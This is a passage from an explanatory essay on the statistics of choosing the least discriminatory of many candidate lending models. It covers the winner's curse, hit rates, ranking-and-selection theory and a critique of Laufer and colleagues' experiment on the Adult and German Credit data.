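Training more candidates raises a(n), but slowly. The lowest of 100 scores is roughly a one-in-100 score, and the lowest of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-1,000 score. On a bell curve, these two scores are only about three quarters of a standard deviation apart, because the curve thins out so quickly. Going from 100 candidates to 200 raises a(n) from 2.51 to 2.75. With a spread of 1 point and noise of 3 points, the second hundred candidates reduce the chosen model's true disparity by less than a tenth of a point on average.

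A simple upper bound for a(n) is √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. It is too high for numbers of candidates that a lender might try (3.03 for 100 and 3.72 for 1,000) but has roughly the right shape. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, use a closer approximation to where the maximum tends to fall:

√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n))

This comes to 2.37 for 100 candidates and 3.12 for 1,000. The averages are slightly higher because the maximum is occasionally much larger than usual. Both formulas grow roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

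More validation data reduces the noise and so raises R. The next table shows the average true gain in percentage points, assuming a spread of 1.3 points and candidates that disagree with one another on 10% of each group. Both figures are in line with the public data sets.

| People per group | R | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
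| 2,000 | 0.77 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Choosing the lowest score among 10 candidates with 2,000 people per group gains slightly more on average than choosing among 100 candidates with 220 people per group. A lender with 220 people per group would need roughly 50,000 candidates to match the average gain from 100 candidates with 2,000 people per group.

The benefit of more data is limited, however, because R can't exceed 1. At 2,000 people per group, the lender already gets 88% of the ideal gain. Unlimited data would improve the result for 100 candidates by 0.4 points, while training 900 more candidates would improve it by 0.8. A lender with a small validation set should focus on getting more data, while one with a large set can benefit from training more models.

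Making the candidates more varied can help more than either, because a larger spread raises both the ideal gain and the reliability. With 100 candidates and noise of 3 points, doubling the spread from 1 point to 2 raises the true gain from 0.8 points to 2.8. The lender therefore has a reason to change the input variables, the settings or the learning algorithm instead of only the random seed. But the formula measures gain from the candidates' average. If the lender adds variety with models that have unusually high disparity, the average will rise along with the spread, and the selected model will be no better than before.

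### Departures from the bell curve

True disparities may not follow a bell curve, and a search gains far more when a few candidates are much better than the rest. Suppose 99 of 100 candidates have a true disparity of 8 points, one has a disparity of 4, and the noise is 1 point. The spread is only 0.4 points, so the formula gives a true gain of about 0.4. But the exceptional model will have the lowest score about nine times in ten, so the average gain is about 3.6 points.

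The opposite case is a distribution with no tail. If half the candidates have a true disparity of 7 points and half have 9, the spread is 1 point, and no method of choosing can gain more than 1 point over the average of 8. Yet for 100 candidates with noise of 1 point, the formula predicts a gain of 1.8 points.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the disparities of real candidate models have longer tails than a normal distribution. If the true disparities were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, those of 225,000 models would cover a range of about 12 points, but Hays and colleagues often saw a range of about 20. Differences between their 45 samples may account for some of the excess.

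In their theory, Hays and colleagues assume that the winner's curse doesn't shrink, on average, when a lower-scoring model replaces the current winner. They don't assume a bell curve. The signal-and-noise model satisfies their assumption, because luck accounts for a fixed share, 1 − R, of a winner's distance from the average, and a lower score is further away. They found many violations in their experiments, with random forests on the employment data among the worst, and they attribute these to the experimental setup. Each pool held 5,000 models, and often only one of them had a given measured disparity, so the experiments captured one model's luck where the theory calls for an average. They expect the assumption to hold for a real lender.

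The formula also assumes that the candidates are independent draws, so a(n) is too large when many of them are near-copies. If a lender's 100 candidates are ten models in ten almost identical versions each, the right value is closer to a(10) = 1.54 than to a(100) = 2.51. Networks from neighboring epochs of one training run can be this similar.

### When choosing the lowest score gains nothing

If all candidates have the same true disparity, R is 0 and so is the true gain. The lender loses only the cost of the search, but it may not notice that it gained nothing. With 100 identical candidates and noise of 3 points, the lowest score will be about 7.5 points below the average score. If the candidates' true disparities have a spread of 1 point, with the same noise, the gap is 7.9 points. A large apparent gain is therefore poor evidence that the search reduced true disparity.

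More data solves this problem only if the errors are random. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied systematic errors. They simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work, in which no method of assignment could do better than chance. A common evaluation method, which uses a statistical model to predict how each refugee would have fared in each city, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data, with one predictive model for choosing assignments and another for evaluating them, does not reliably fix this, because the two models can share the same systematic errors. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues found in the journal *Management Science*, all but two relied on this kind of evaluation.

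A lender measuring selection rates is in a better position, because it doesn't have to predict unseen outcomes. But US lenders outside the mortgage market generally don't collect applicants' race, and often infer it from surnames and addresses. If those inferences are wrong more often for some kinds of applicant, models that favor the misclassified applicants will have consistently misleading scores. A larger validation set won't remove this error, and the test set will have it too.

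### When it does harm

Choosing the lowest score can do worse than picking at random if the worse candidates also have noisier scores. Suppose 50 candidates have a true disparity of 8 points and noise of 0.5, while another 50 have a true disparity of 9 points and noise of 3. The lowest score will be around 6.9 in the first group and around 2.3 in the second. The selected model will therefore almost always come from the second group and have a true disparity of 9 points, compared with an average of 8.5 for a random pick.

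Unequal noise can arise if the lender scores some candidates on fewer people, perhaps because those candidates need an input missing from older records. It can also arise when all candidates share a validation set, because a model that often disagrees with the others has a noisier score relative to theirs. Unequal noise alone does no harm on average if the noisy candidates are otherwise as good as the rest, but it wastes some of the potential gain. The remedy is to pull each score toward the average before ranking the candidates, with less reliable scores pulled further.

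A negative relationship between noise and true disparity is more damaging, because it means the most discriminatory candidates tend to have the luckiest scores. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the share of the apparent gain that is real is no longer R but

(s² + ρsσ) / (s² + σ² + 2ρsσ)

The average gain is negative when the correlation ρ is below −s/σ, where s is the spread and σ is the noise. With a spread of 1 point and noise of 3, that means any correlation below −0.33. At −0.5, the lowest-scoring of 100 candidates will appear 6.6 points better than average but actually be half a point worse. If the noise is smaller than the spread, no correlation can make the gain negative, since ρ can't go below −1. Reliable scores therefore keep the lender's average gain from being negative, and they also increase it.

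Random sampling doesn't produce such a correlation on average, but it can in a particular validation set. Suppose the candidates differ mainly in how readily they approve people with short credit histories, who make up 20% of women and 15% of men in the population. The more lenient models then have less disparity, because leniency helps more women than men. In a validation set of 200 women and 200 men, short histories have about a 9% chance of being more common among the men. If they are, leniency will seem to increase disparity, and the lender will tend to choose one of the strictest models, which are the most discriminatory. Training more candidates of the same kind would make this worse. With 2,000 women and 2,000 men, the chance of such a reversal is well under one in 10,000.

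The last danger is that the selected model has less disparity but is also less accurate. A model that approves people at random has no disparity but is useless to a lender. Among useful models the loss of accuracy is smaller, and the same arithmetic gives its size. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the candidates and a correlation of 0.6 with true disparity, so that less discriminatory models tend to be less accurate. With 100 candidates and an R of 0.5, the selected model's true disparity is 1.77 standard deviations below average. Its accuracy will therefore be below average by 0.6 × 1.77 × 0.5, or about half a point. Setting a minimum accuracy limits the loss, though noise in measuring accuracy makes the limit inexact. Less discriminatory models can also be more accurate, as they were among the speech models of Ginjala and colleagues, and selection then improves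 both.

Approval rates can fall along with accuracy. A model that approves 6% of men and 5% of women has a disparity of 1 percentage point because it rejects nearly everyone. If the candidate models approve different shares of applicants overall, choosing the lowest disparity will favor models that approve very few people or nearly all of them. A lender can prevent this by adjusting each model's cutoff so that they all approve the same share of applicants before comparing disparities.

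## How often a rejected model was the better one

A lender that tries more candidates can expect to select a less discriminatory model, but it also rejects more models that might have been better. After a large enough search, it will almost certainly have rejected a model with less disparity than the one it kept.

### Two candidates

With two candidates, the lender picks the better one unless noise reverses their order. How often that happens depends on the correlation between a candidate's score and its true disparity. In the signal-and-noise model this correlation is √R, the square root of the scores' reliability. The chance of success follows from a formula in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*:

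chance of picking the better of two = 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π

One way to see why the formula holds is to plot the true difference between the two candidates on one axis and the difference in their noise on the other, each divided by its standard deviation. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. Noise reverses the order only if the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(√R). When R is 0.5, each wedge covers 45 degrees and the two together cover a quarter of the circle, so the lender picks the better model 75% of the time. That share is 60% when R is 0.1 and 90% when R is 0.9.

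### Many candidates

With more than two candidates, the *hit rate* is the chance that the model with the lowest score is also the one with the lowest true disparity. Climate statisticians have the same problem when they ask whether the wettest day at one weather station was also the wettest at another. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, give an exact formula for it. In the lender's terms, it is

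hit rate = n × average of Fⁿ⁻¹

Here F is the probability that another randomly drawn candidate is worse than a given candidate, with both a higher score and a higher true disparity. A candidate ranks first on both measures if all n − 1 others are worse on both, which has probability Fⁿ⁻¹. The formula averages this probability over the values a candidate might have and multiplies by n because any of the n candidates could rank first on both. If the scores are pure noise, the result is 1/n.

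The table gives approximate hit rates for the same lender as before, with a spread of 1.3 points and candidates that disagree with one another on 10% of each group.

| Candidates | Pure chance | 220 people per group | 2,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 61% |
| 100 | 1% | 12% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 34% |

With 2,000 people per group, increasing the number of candidate models from 10 to 1,000 lowers the hit rate from 61% to 34% but raises the average true gain from 1.8 points to 3.7.

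The hit rate falls as the number of candidates grows because more of them are nearly as good as the best one. Among 10 candidates, about two others on average have a true disparity within 1 point of the best one's. Among 100 there are about four, and among 1,000 about eight. The noise in each score stays the same, so there are more close candidates that might score better than the best one by chance. If one of them does, the lender picks a model that is nearly as good as the best of 1,000, and probably better than the best of 10.

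*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* simulates much noisier scores, whose correlation with the true values is only 0.25. The hit rate falls from 58% with two candidates to 18% with ten and 11% with 20. Relative to chance, which is 1/n for n candidates, it rises from 1.2 times with two candidates to 2.2 times with 20. The essay's conclusion that the hit rate approaches 1/n as n grows is therefore misleading, although both do approach zero. The scores still help identify the best candidate, even though the lender becomes less likely to find it as the number of candidates grows.

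The hit rate falls to zero because of an old theorem about pairs of correlated variables, which Sibuya (1960) studied in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*. Engelke, Kabluchko and Schlather (2012), in *Maxima of independent, non-identically distributed Gaussian vectors*, state that for normal variables with a correlation below 1, the largest value of one variable and the largest value of the other become independent as the number of pairs grows. The same holds for the smallest values. Dombry and colleagues prove that the hit rate tends to zero exactly when the two extremes become independent. So for any R below 1, a large enough search will almost always fail to select the best candidate.

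The lender can prevent this by collecting more data as it adds candidates. Engelke and colleagues describe an exception to Sibuya's result, due to Hüsler and Reiss. The extremes stay linked if the correlation approaches 1 as the number of pairs, n, grows, and its distance from 1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/ln n. The lender's validation set therefore has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates. According to the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a 50% hit rate requires a correlation of 0.66 with five candidates, 0.78 with ten and 0.91 with 100. For these correlations, our lender would need about 460, 940 and 2,900 people per group. From ten candidates upward, each doubling of the number of candidates requires roughly 600 more people per group.

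These results assume that disparities across the candidate models follow a bell curve. If one candidate has a much smaller disparity than the rest, the lender will usually find it. But the size of a disparity can't go below zero, so a pool with many nearly fair models will contain many near-ties for first place, and crowding can be worse than the table suggests.

### How many rejected models were better

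A miss means that at least one rejected model had less disparity than the selected one, but there may have been several. *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant* (David, O'Connell and Yang, 1977) gives the theory for working out how many. It derives where items ranked on one variable would rank on a second, correlated variable.

For the lender with 100 candidates and 2,000 people per group, an average of about two of the 99 rejected models are truly less discriminatory than the selected one. With 220 people per group, the average is about 16. The chance that at least one rejected model was better is 56% with 2,000 people per group, but the chance that a rejected model picked at random was better is only about 2%. With 220 people per group, these chances are 88% and 16%.

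An applicant's lawyer would therefore usually find a better model by comparing all 99 rejected models with the selected one, but would usually fail if they had to name one in advance without seeing any scores.

### Guaranteeing a correct choice

Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how to pick the best of several options from noisy measurements, a field called *ranking and selection*. They call the chance of picking the best option the *probability of correct selection*. In 1954 Bechhofer showed how to choose a sample size that achieves a desired probability, if the experimenter specifies how far apart the options are.

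The proviso is necessary because two options can be so close that a fixed amount of data can't reliably separate them. Bechhofer's solution, as *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) explains, was to have the experimenter choose δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. The guarantee applies only when the best option beats every other by at least δ. If the runner-up is closer than that, the two are in the *indifference zone*, where the experimenter doesn't mind which one wins. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) sets out the modern form of the guarantee, in which the required probability must exceed 1/n because picking at random from n options already achieves 1/n.

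Suppose the lender sets δ at 1 point and wants a 95% chance of a correct selection. The hardest case the guarantee covers is when every other candidate is exactly 1 point worse than the best. In that case, the lender needs about 5,400 people per group with two candidates, about 11,700 with ten, and about 18,500 with 100.

Even then, the guarantee would rarely apply to a real search. Among 100 candidates with a spread of 1.3 points, the best and second-best are about half a point apart on average, so most searches fall in the indifference zone. A more useful goal is a *good selection*, which *Ranking and Selection with Covariates for Personalized Decision Making* (2017) defines as picking any of the good alternatives. For the lender, these would be all the candidates within δ of the best. Choosing one of the best model's four or so near-rivals would then count as a success.

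Much of this literature also assumes that each option needs its own measurements. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2023) starts from the fact that the probability of correct selection falls to zero as options are added, unless the total number of measurements grows at least in proportion to the number of options. A lender can run every candidate model on the same applicants, so each additional model takes more computing time but no new applicants.

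### Measuring the hit rate on a test set

Nobody can observe a real lender's hit rate, because it depends on true disparities. Researchers, including Laufer and colleagues, instead check how often the model with the lowest disparity on the validation set also has the lowest disparity on a test set. This understates the true hit rate because chance also affects which model has the lowest disparity on the test set.

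With equal noise in the two sets, the correlation between a candidate's two scores is R, which is lower than √R. When R is 0.5 for two candidates, the validation and test sets favor the same model with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π, or 67%, although the validation set favors the better model 75% of the time. Both sets favor the better model in 58% of cases and the worse one in 8%. In the remaining third they disagree, and each is right half the time, so the validation set chose correctly in half of the cases where the test set suggests it failed.

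The understatement is larger with many candidates. With 100 candidates and 2,000 people per group in each set, the same model would be selected on both sets about 29% of the time, compared with a true hit rate of 44%. With 220 people per group, those figures fall to about 4% and 12%. The search is still useful in this last example, despite the measured hit rate of 4%, because the selected model's disparity is on average 1.7 points below that of a typical candidate.

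A larger test set brings the measured hit rate closer to the true one. If the test scores have reliability R′, the correlation between the two sets of scores is √(R × R′). In the two-candidate example, a test set four times as large as the validation set has a reliability of 0.8 and raises the measured hit rate from 67% to 72%. Only an unlimited test set would show the true rate of 75%. If the two sets are the same size, a researcher can correct for the noise by using the correlation between validation and test scores across the candidates as an estimate of R, then putting the square root of R into the formulas above to get the true hit rate. This works only if the two sets contain different people, because shared people would give both scores some of the same noise.

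### What a miss costs

Every miss lowers the hit rate equally, however bad it is. The *shortfall* measures how bad a miss is as the selected model's true disparity minus that of the best candidate, so it is zero after a hit. In ranking and selection, the average shortfall is called the *expected opportunity cost*. *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* (2022) treats it as a standard of success alongside the probability of correct selection.

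Suppose a lender tries five models and gets the validation scores in the second column. The last two columns show two possible sets of true disparities, all in percentage points.

| Model | Measured | True, case 1 | True, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| B | 8.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| C | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| D | 3.9 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| E | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

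The lender selects D in both cases, although E would have been better. In case 1, D is 0.2 points worse than E, so the lender did almost as well as it could have. D also beats the average candidate by 1.3 points. In case 2, D is 3 points worse than E and slightly worse than the average candidate.

Case 1 is much more common because chance reverses a small difference more easily than a large one. With 2,000 people per group, the comparison of D and E has a standard error of 1 point. D then gets the lower score in 42% of searches if it is truly worse by 0.2 points, but in only about 1 in 700 if it is worse by 3 points.

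This limits the average loss from choosing between any two models. When the models are very close, the lender often picks the worse one but loses little, and when they are far apart, it almost never picks the worse one. The average loss peaks at 17% of the error in comparing the models, when the true difference is about three quarters of that error. So with 2,000 people per group, the lender loses at most 0.17 points on average. With 220, where the error is 3 points, it loses at most about 0.5 points on average.

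With more candidates, the average shortfall is the ideal gain minus the true gain:

average shortfall = a(n) × s × (1 − √R)

For our lender with 2,000 people per group, the shortfall is 0.2 points with 10 candidates, 0.4 with 100 and 0.5 with 1,000. With 220 people per group, it is 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0 points. Like the gain, the shortfall grows with the number of candidates, because the best model in the pool improves faster than the lender's choice does. A larger shortfall in a larger search therefore doesn't mean the lender chose a worse model. The lender can compare shortfalls fairly only between searches of the same pool.

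Zrnic and Fithian use the same quantity for individual candidates, each with its own gap from the true best. Their method for correcting the winner's curse largely ignores candidates whose gaps are large compared with the noise, because they are unlikely to win. A hundred candidates, 95 of them clearly bad, therefore pose roughly the same problem as five.

### Which measure matters

An applicant the lender turned down can learn little about their own case from either number. Suppose models D and E disagree about 10% of women, and the whole shortfall comes from their approval rates for women. In case 1, among 1,000 women who apply, E would approve about 51 whom D denies and deny about 49 whom D approves. In case 2, these numbers would be 65 and 35. For women as a group, the choice between the models barely matters in case 1 but matters a good deal in case 2. In both cases, though, it changes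 the outcome for about 100 individual women, and each of them has as much at stake in one case as in the other.

A firm that wants to reduce disparity should care mainly about the gain and the shortfall. If 10,000 women apply each year, a shortfall of 0.2 points means 20 fewer of them are approved, and one of 3 points means 300 fewer. The firm can also use the average shortfall to see how much it could gain by measuring its existing candidate models better. A low hit rate alone is no reason for the firm to change its choice, because the model with the lowest score is still its best guess. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* similarly points out that a selection procedure that rewards only first place will reject candidates that are excellent but not quite the best.

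If a court asks whether any model the firm tried was better than the one it chose, the relevant measure is the hit rate, and after a large search the answer will nearly always be yes. The shortfall is relevant if the court asks whether one was *materially* better. Laufer and colleagues favor the second question, since they define a less discriminatory alternative as one with a projected disparity "significantly lower" than the original model's. They also have a computational reason for allowing some margin. Even a firm with complete information about its applicants may be unable to find the least discriminatory model in any practical amount of time, because the problem is NP-hard, which means no fast general method for solving it is known. But they prove that such a firm can efficiently get as close to the minimum disparity as it likes. If the law disregards differences smaller than some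 set amount, and the firm's model is within that distance of the best one, then even a plaintiff who finds the best model can't show that it is materially better. Such a margin would work like Bechhofer's δ, with a court or regulator deciding how large a difference matters.

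## The experiment with 10,000 models on two data sets

The gains and hit rates reported so far come mostly from formulas. Laufer and colleagues measured both on real data by simulating the lender's search thousands of times. On one data set, the selected model was less discriminatory than a typical candidate in nearly every search. On the other, choosing by validation score did little better than choosing at random.

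### The data and the models

The larger data set is Adult, the income benchmark that Hays and colleagues also used. It describes 32,561 Americans from 1994 census data. The smaller one is German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants whom the models sort by creditworthiness. Disparity on both is the gap in selection rates between men and women. On Adult, "selecting" someone only means predicting a high income, so only the German Credit task resembles a lender's decision.

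The models used few facts about each person. For Adult, these were marital status, weekly working hours, education and type of employer. For German Credit, they were credit history, the amount requested, unemployment, the size of the loan relative to income, and time at the current address. According to Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, German Credit has 20 attributes, so the experiment left out three quarters of them.

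Laufer and colleagues tried logistic regression, single decision trees and random forests, mostly with the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library. They limited the trees in each forest to five levels of branching. They gave the rarer outcome extra weight in training so that both outcomes counted equally overall. About a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so this weighting leads a model to select more people than it otherwise would.

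### The simulated search

The researchers divided each data set into training, validation and test sets. They then made new models by resampling the training set and retraining. For random forests, they also ran a search that changed only the random seed, which brought the total to four searches on each data set. They trained 10,000 models in each search, or 80,000 in all, and recorded every model's disparity on all three sets.

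Each pool of 10,000 represents the models a firm might have trained. To simulate one search, the researchers drew up to 100 models from the pool and selected the one with the lowest disparity on the validation set. They compared its disparity on the test set with the average for all the models drawn, and checked whether any of the others had a lower test disparity. They repeated this 2,000 times for each number of models drawn.

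They argue for choosing the lowest score because all the candidates in a search come from the same training procedure, so the firm has no reason to trust one score more than another.

The comparison with the average tests whether the selected model beats a typical candidate. The hit rate measures how often it is the best of those tried, although noise in the test set makes the measured rate too low. The published results don't compare the selected model's validation score with its test score, so they don't show whether its disparity was as low as measured in validation.

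### The results

The table gives results for searches among 100 candidates. Changes are relative to the average candidate, and changes in disparity are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change the researchers call statistically significant.

| Data set | Model type | Source of variation | Change in disparity | Change in utility | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | Resampling | −4.53* | −0.0110 | 73.1% |
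| Adult | Logistic regression | Resampling | −1.70* | −0.0189* | 63.9% |
| Adult | Random forest | Seed | −0.58* | +0.0130* | 29.8% |
| Adult | Random forest | Resampling | −0.96* | +0.0119* | 37.4% |
| German Credit | Decision tree | Resampling | −0.19 | −0.0008 | 1.05% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | Resampling | −1.36 | −0.0061 | 1.75% |
| German Credit | Random forest | Seed | +0.15 | −0.0032 | 0.40% |
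| German Credit | Random forest | Resampling | −0.61 | +0.0034 | 1.25% |

A blind choice among 100 models would have a hit rate of 1%. All four searches on Adult had far higher hit rates and reduced disparity. On German Credit, the hit rates were close to 1% and no change was significant.

Laufer and colleagues also report results for resampled forests on Adult with 2 to 100 candidates. As the number of candidates rose, the selected model's average disparity on the test set kept falling, but the hit rate fell too, as the formulas predict.

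### How much the misses cost on Adult

Random forests had the lowest hit rates on Adult, but their misses probably had little effect. If the validation and test sets were equally large and the candidates' disparities followed a bell curve, we can use the signal-and-noise model to estimate reliability from each hit rate, then combine that estimate with the measured gain to get the spread. The results are rough because the researchers don't give the sizes of the two sets.

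| Search on Adult | Reliability (R) | Spread, in points | Estimated true hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | 0.98 | 1.8 | about 80% |
| Logistic regression, resampling | 0.96 | 0.7 | about 75% |
| Random forest, seed | 0.78 | 0.3 | about 45% |
| Random forest, resampling | 0.84 | 0.4 | about 50% |

On these estimates, the average shortfall was less than 0.1 points in every search. A firm using random forests would have rejected a better model about half the time, but that model would typically have been better by a negligible amount. The selected model's validation score would have been only about 0.2 points too low.

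The forests' gains were small, and their misses did little harm, because the candidates barely differed. A few changed records can alter a whole branch of a single tree, but a forest has 100 trees by default, so the effects of a new seed or sample largely cancel out.

The estimated spreads for logistic regression and random forests are smaller than the 1.0 and 1.3 points that Hays and colleagues found on Adult. That fits their expectation that models trained on more data vary less, although their experiment also differed in measuring disparity by race and using forests of only ten trees. Random forests had the lowest average disparity on Adult in their experiment but the highest here, so a lender can't assume that one type of model is generally less discriminatory.

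### What happened to utility

The researchers measured how useful a model is to the firm with the formula

utility = TPR − λ × FPR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of qualified people the model accepts. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified people it accepts, and λ sets how much the firm minds accepting them. A perfect model has a utility of 1. If λ is 1, a rise of 0.013 in utility could mean the model accepts an extra 1.3% of qualified people and no more unqualified ones. The researchers don't give the λ they used, so readers can't convert the changes in the table into accuracy or money.

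On Adult, utility rose in both forest searches and fell for logistic regression. It also fell for decision trees, but not significantly. The searches had no minimum utility, so they could select a less useful model. Laufer and colleagues, however, define a less discriminatory alternative as at least as accurate as the original. If utility is a proxy for accuracy, the forest searches met that condition on average and the logistic regression search did not. A lender that first discarded the less useful candidates might have found a smaller reduction in disparity.

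Utility and disparity can improve together because some mistakes make both worse. Suppose the model selects men at a higher rate than women. Rejecting a qualified woman or accepting an unqualified man lowers utility and widens the gap, so a model that makes fewer of these mistakes has higher utility and a smaller gap. Rejecting a qualified man or accepting an unqualified woman also lowers utility but narrows the gap. The selected logistic regressions probably made more of these gap-narrowing mistakes.

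The researchers also prove how useful a model can be before reducing its disparity to zero must cost utility. Let group 1 be the group with the larger share of qualified people. The threshold is

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who are qualified, and n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of qualified and unqualified people. For any model with a utility of U* or less, some other decision rule has no disparity and at least as much utility.

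*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives an example population of 50 people. In group 1, 15 of the 35 people are qualified, and in group 2, 5 of the 15 are. If λ is 1, the threshold is 0.952. A rule can reach it by accepting all 20 qualified people and, on average, 1.43 of the 10 unqualified people in group 2. This raises group 2's selection rate from 33% to 43%, the same as group 1's.

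On both real data sets, the threshold was well above the utility that the models achieved. In principle, the disparity could therefore be removed without lowering utility, although the proof assumes a decision maker who knows exactly who is qualified, which no lender does. The retrained models covered only a small part of the range that the theorem allows, so the experiment shows what blind retraining can achieve but provides little evidence of how much a better search could reduce the disparity.

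### Why German Credit came out differently

Laufer and colleagues attribute the weak results on German Credit to the much smaller sample and to the models having very little disparity to begin with.

The sample size alone makes the ranking unreliable. Suppose the validation set was a fifth of the data, or 200 people, half of them women. Accepting one more woman would then change the disparity by one percentage point. If two models disagreed on 10% of each group, the noise in each candidate's score would be about 3.2 points. The candidates' true disparities would need a spread of more than 3 points to outweigh that noise.

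Still, a small sample doesn't fully explain hit rates near 1%. Retraining on a few hundred people should also make the candidates differ more. If their spread were as large as the noise, the measured hit rate would be about 11% under the signal-and-noise model.

The low starting disparity can explain the rest if the search minimized the size of the gap, regardless of which group it favored. The researchers define disparity as a signed number and say they sometimes use its absolute value, but they don't specify which one the search minimized. Their explanation makes most sense if the search minimized the absolute value, because a small starting gap wouldn't have limited a search for the lowest signed number.

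When candidates lie on both sides of zero, many of them nearly tie for the smallest gap. Let r be the correlation between the candidates' signed disparities on the validation and test sets. If both sets of disparities follow a bell curve centered on zero, then for n candidates

hit rate ≈ 1 / (n√(1 − r²))

With 100 candidates, a correlation of 0.8 gives a hit rate of only 1.7%. If all the candidates clearly favored men, the same correlation would give about 32%. Even with the 1.7% hit rate, the search would be useful, because the selected model's gap on the test set would be 40% smaller than a typical candidate's. The logistic regressions on German Credit could be an example, with a hit rate of 1.75% and an average reduction of 1.4 points.

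The results could also be due to chance. Blind choice would produce an average of 20 hits in 2,000 searches, and the four totals on German Credit were 21, 35, 8 and 25. The searches all drew on the same pool of models, and each model appeared in about 20 of them, so one that happened to score well on both sets could produce many hits. Allowing for this, the number of hits under blind choice has a standard deviation of about 11, and none of the four totals is surprising. The hit rates therefore can't show whether the validation scores on German Credit were informative.

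### One split of the data

As Laufer and colleagues describe the experiment, they split each data set only once. All 2,000 repetitions used the same validation and test sets and differed only in which models they drew. If the women in the test set happened to suit certain models, this chance effect was present in every repetition, and running more repetitions would not reduce it.

The confidence intervals therefore measure how much the result depends on which candidate models a firm happens to train. A lender about to use the model on new applicants mainly needs to know how much the result would change with different people, and the intervals don't measure that.

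How much this matters on Adult depends on the size of the gain. If the test set held a fifth of the data, it had about 6,500 people, a third of them women. The noise in one decision tree's test score would then be about 0.8 points, even if the trees disagreed with one another on 20% of each group. The trees' gain was 4.5 points, so it would almost certainly hold up on a new split. The gain from changing a forest's seed is less secure because it was only 0.6 points. That is three times the noise if the forests disagreed on 1% of each group, but only 1.4 times if they disagreed on 5%.

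A better design would repeat the whole experiment on many splits, or on many samples, as Hays and colleagues later did with their 45.

The asterisks in the results table are also ambiguous, because the researchers describe the significance test in two ways. They first say that a result is significant according to a 95% confidence interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 2,000 repetitions. Under that test, a reduction is significant only if at least about 97.5% of the searches lowered disparity. They then say that a change is significant if at least 95% of the searches went in the same direction. A reduction that appeared in 96% of searches would be significant only under the second description.

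Either way, the test concerns the result of a single search, which varies much more than the average over 2,000. This is useful because a firm runs only one search. The logistic regressions on German Credit reduced disparity by 1.36 points on average, more than either forest search on Adult, but this result has no asterisk because too many individual searches failed to reduce disparity. The average effect may not be zero even when the asterisk is missing, and an effect with an asterisk may not recur on another test set.

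### Few features and tied models

The small number of features may have made the candidates on Adult unusually easy to rank. Many people in the data share the same marital status, education, type of employer and working hours, and a model has to make the same decision about all of them. Suppose the people with one such combination make up 4% of the men and 1% of the women. A tree that accepts them has a disparity 3 points higher than an otherwise identical tree that rejects them. With thousands of people in each set, the difference will be close to 3 points in both validation and test, so the search will usually rank the two trees correctly.

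When a lender uses hundreds of detailed features, few of its applicants match on all of them. Its models are more likely to disagree about scattered individuals, whose effects on disparity partly cancel out and are harder to measure. Such a lender can therefore probably expect hit rates lower than 64% and 73%.

Ties could also have raised the hit rate. Two trees that make the same decision about everyone have equal disparities on both sets, so if theirs are the lowest, selecting either tree can count as a hit. If the 100 candidates included only 25 distinct models, a random choice could have a hit rate of 4%. The researchers don't report how common ties were or how they counted them. Complete ties were probably rare among the decision trees, because scikit-learn's default settings let a tree grow until it has separated even unusual combinations of features, and those combinations differ between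 training samples.

Laufer and colleagues present the experiment as a test of whether simple methods can work in some cases. They don't claim that their search is the best available or that a court would find it reasonable, and they call for studies of searches in real lending and employment. They have published their code, so other researchers could rerun the experiment with more splits and more features.

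### The earlier version of the paper

The earlier version is dated August 2024, and the final version appeared at a computer science and law conference in March 2025. Both contain the same results table, so the revision added no evidence about selection.

The reductions on Adult come from held-out test data, according to the final version. A figure caption in the earlier version described them as gains on the training set, which would be no evidence that they hold out of sample. That caption was probably a mistake, because the procedure and the title of the results table already specified test data in 2024.

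The earlier version also defines the false positive rate as a share of the whole population, although its theorem uses a share of unqualified people only. The final version adopts the standard definition but reports the same utility figures, so their scale is somewhat uncertain. The missing value of λ adds to this uncertainty.

The final version makes more modest claims about the search. In 2024, Laufer and colleagues wrote that simple strategies let firms "reliably unearth less discriminatory models that generalize to new populations". The final version drops that sentence, which was too strong for a method that had worked on one of two data sets. It also adds a legal conclusion, that it may be unwise to punish firms for having considered and rejected models that later prove less discriminatory.

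## Why the winning score misleads, and how to check the selected model

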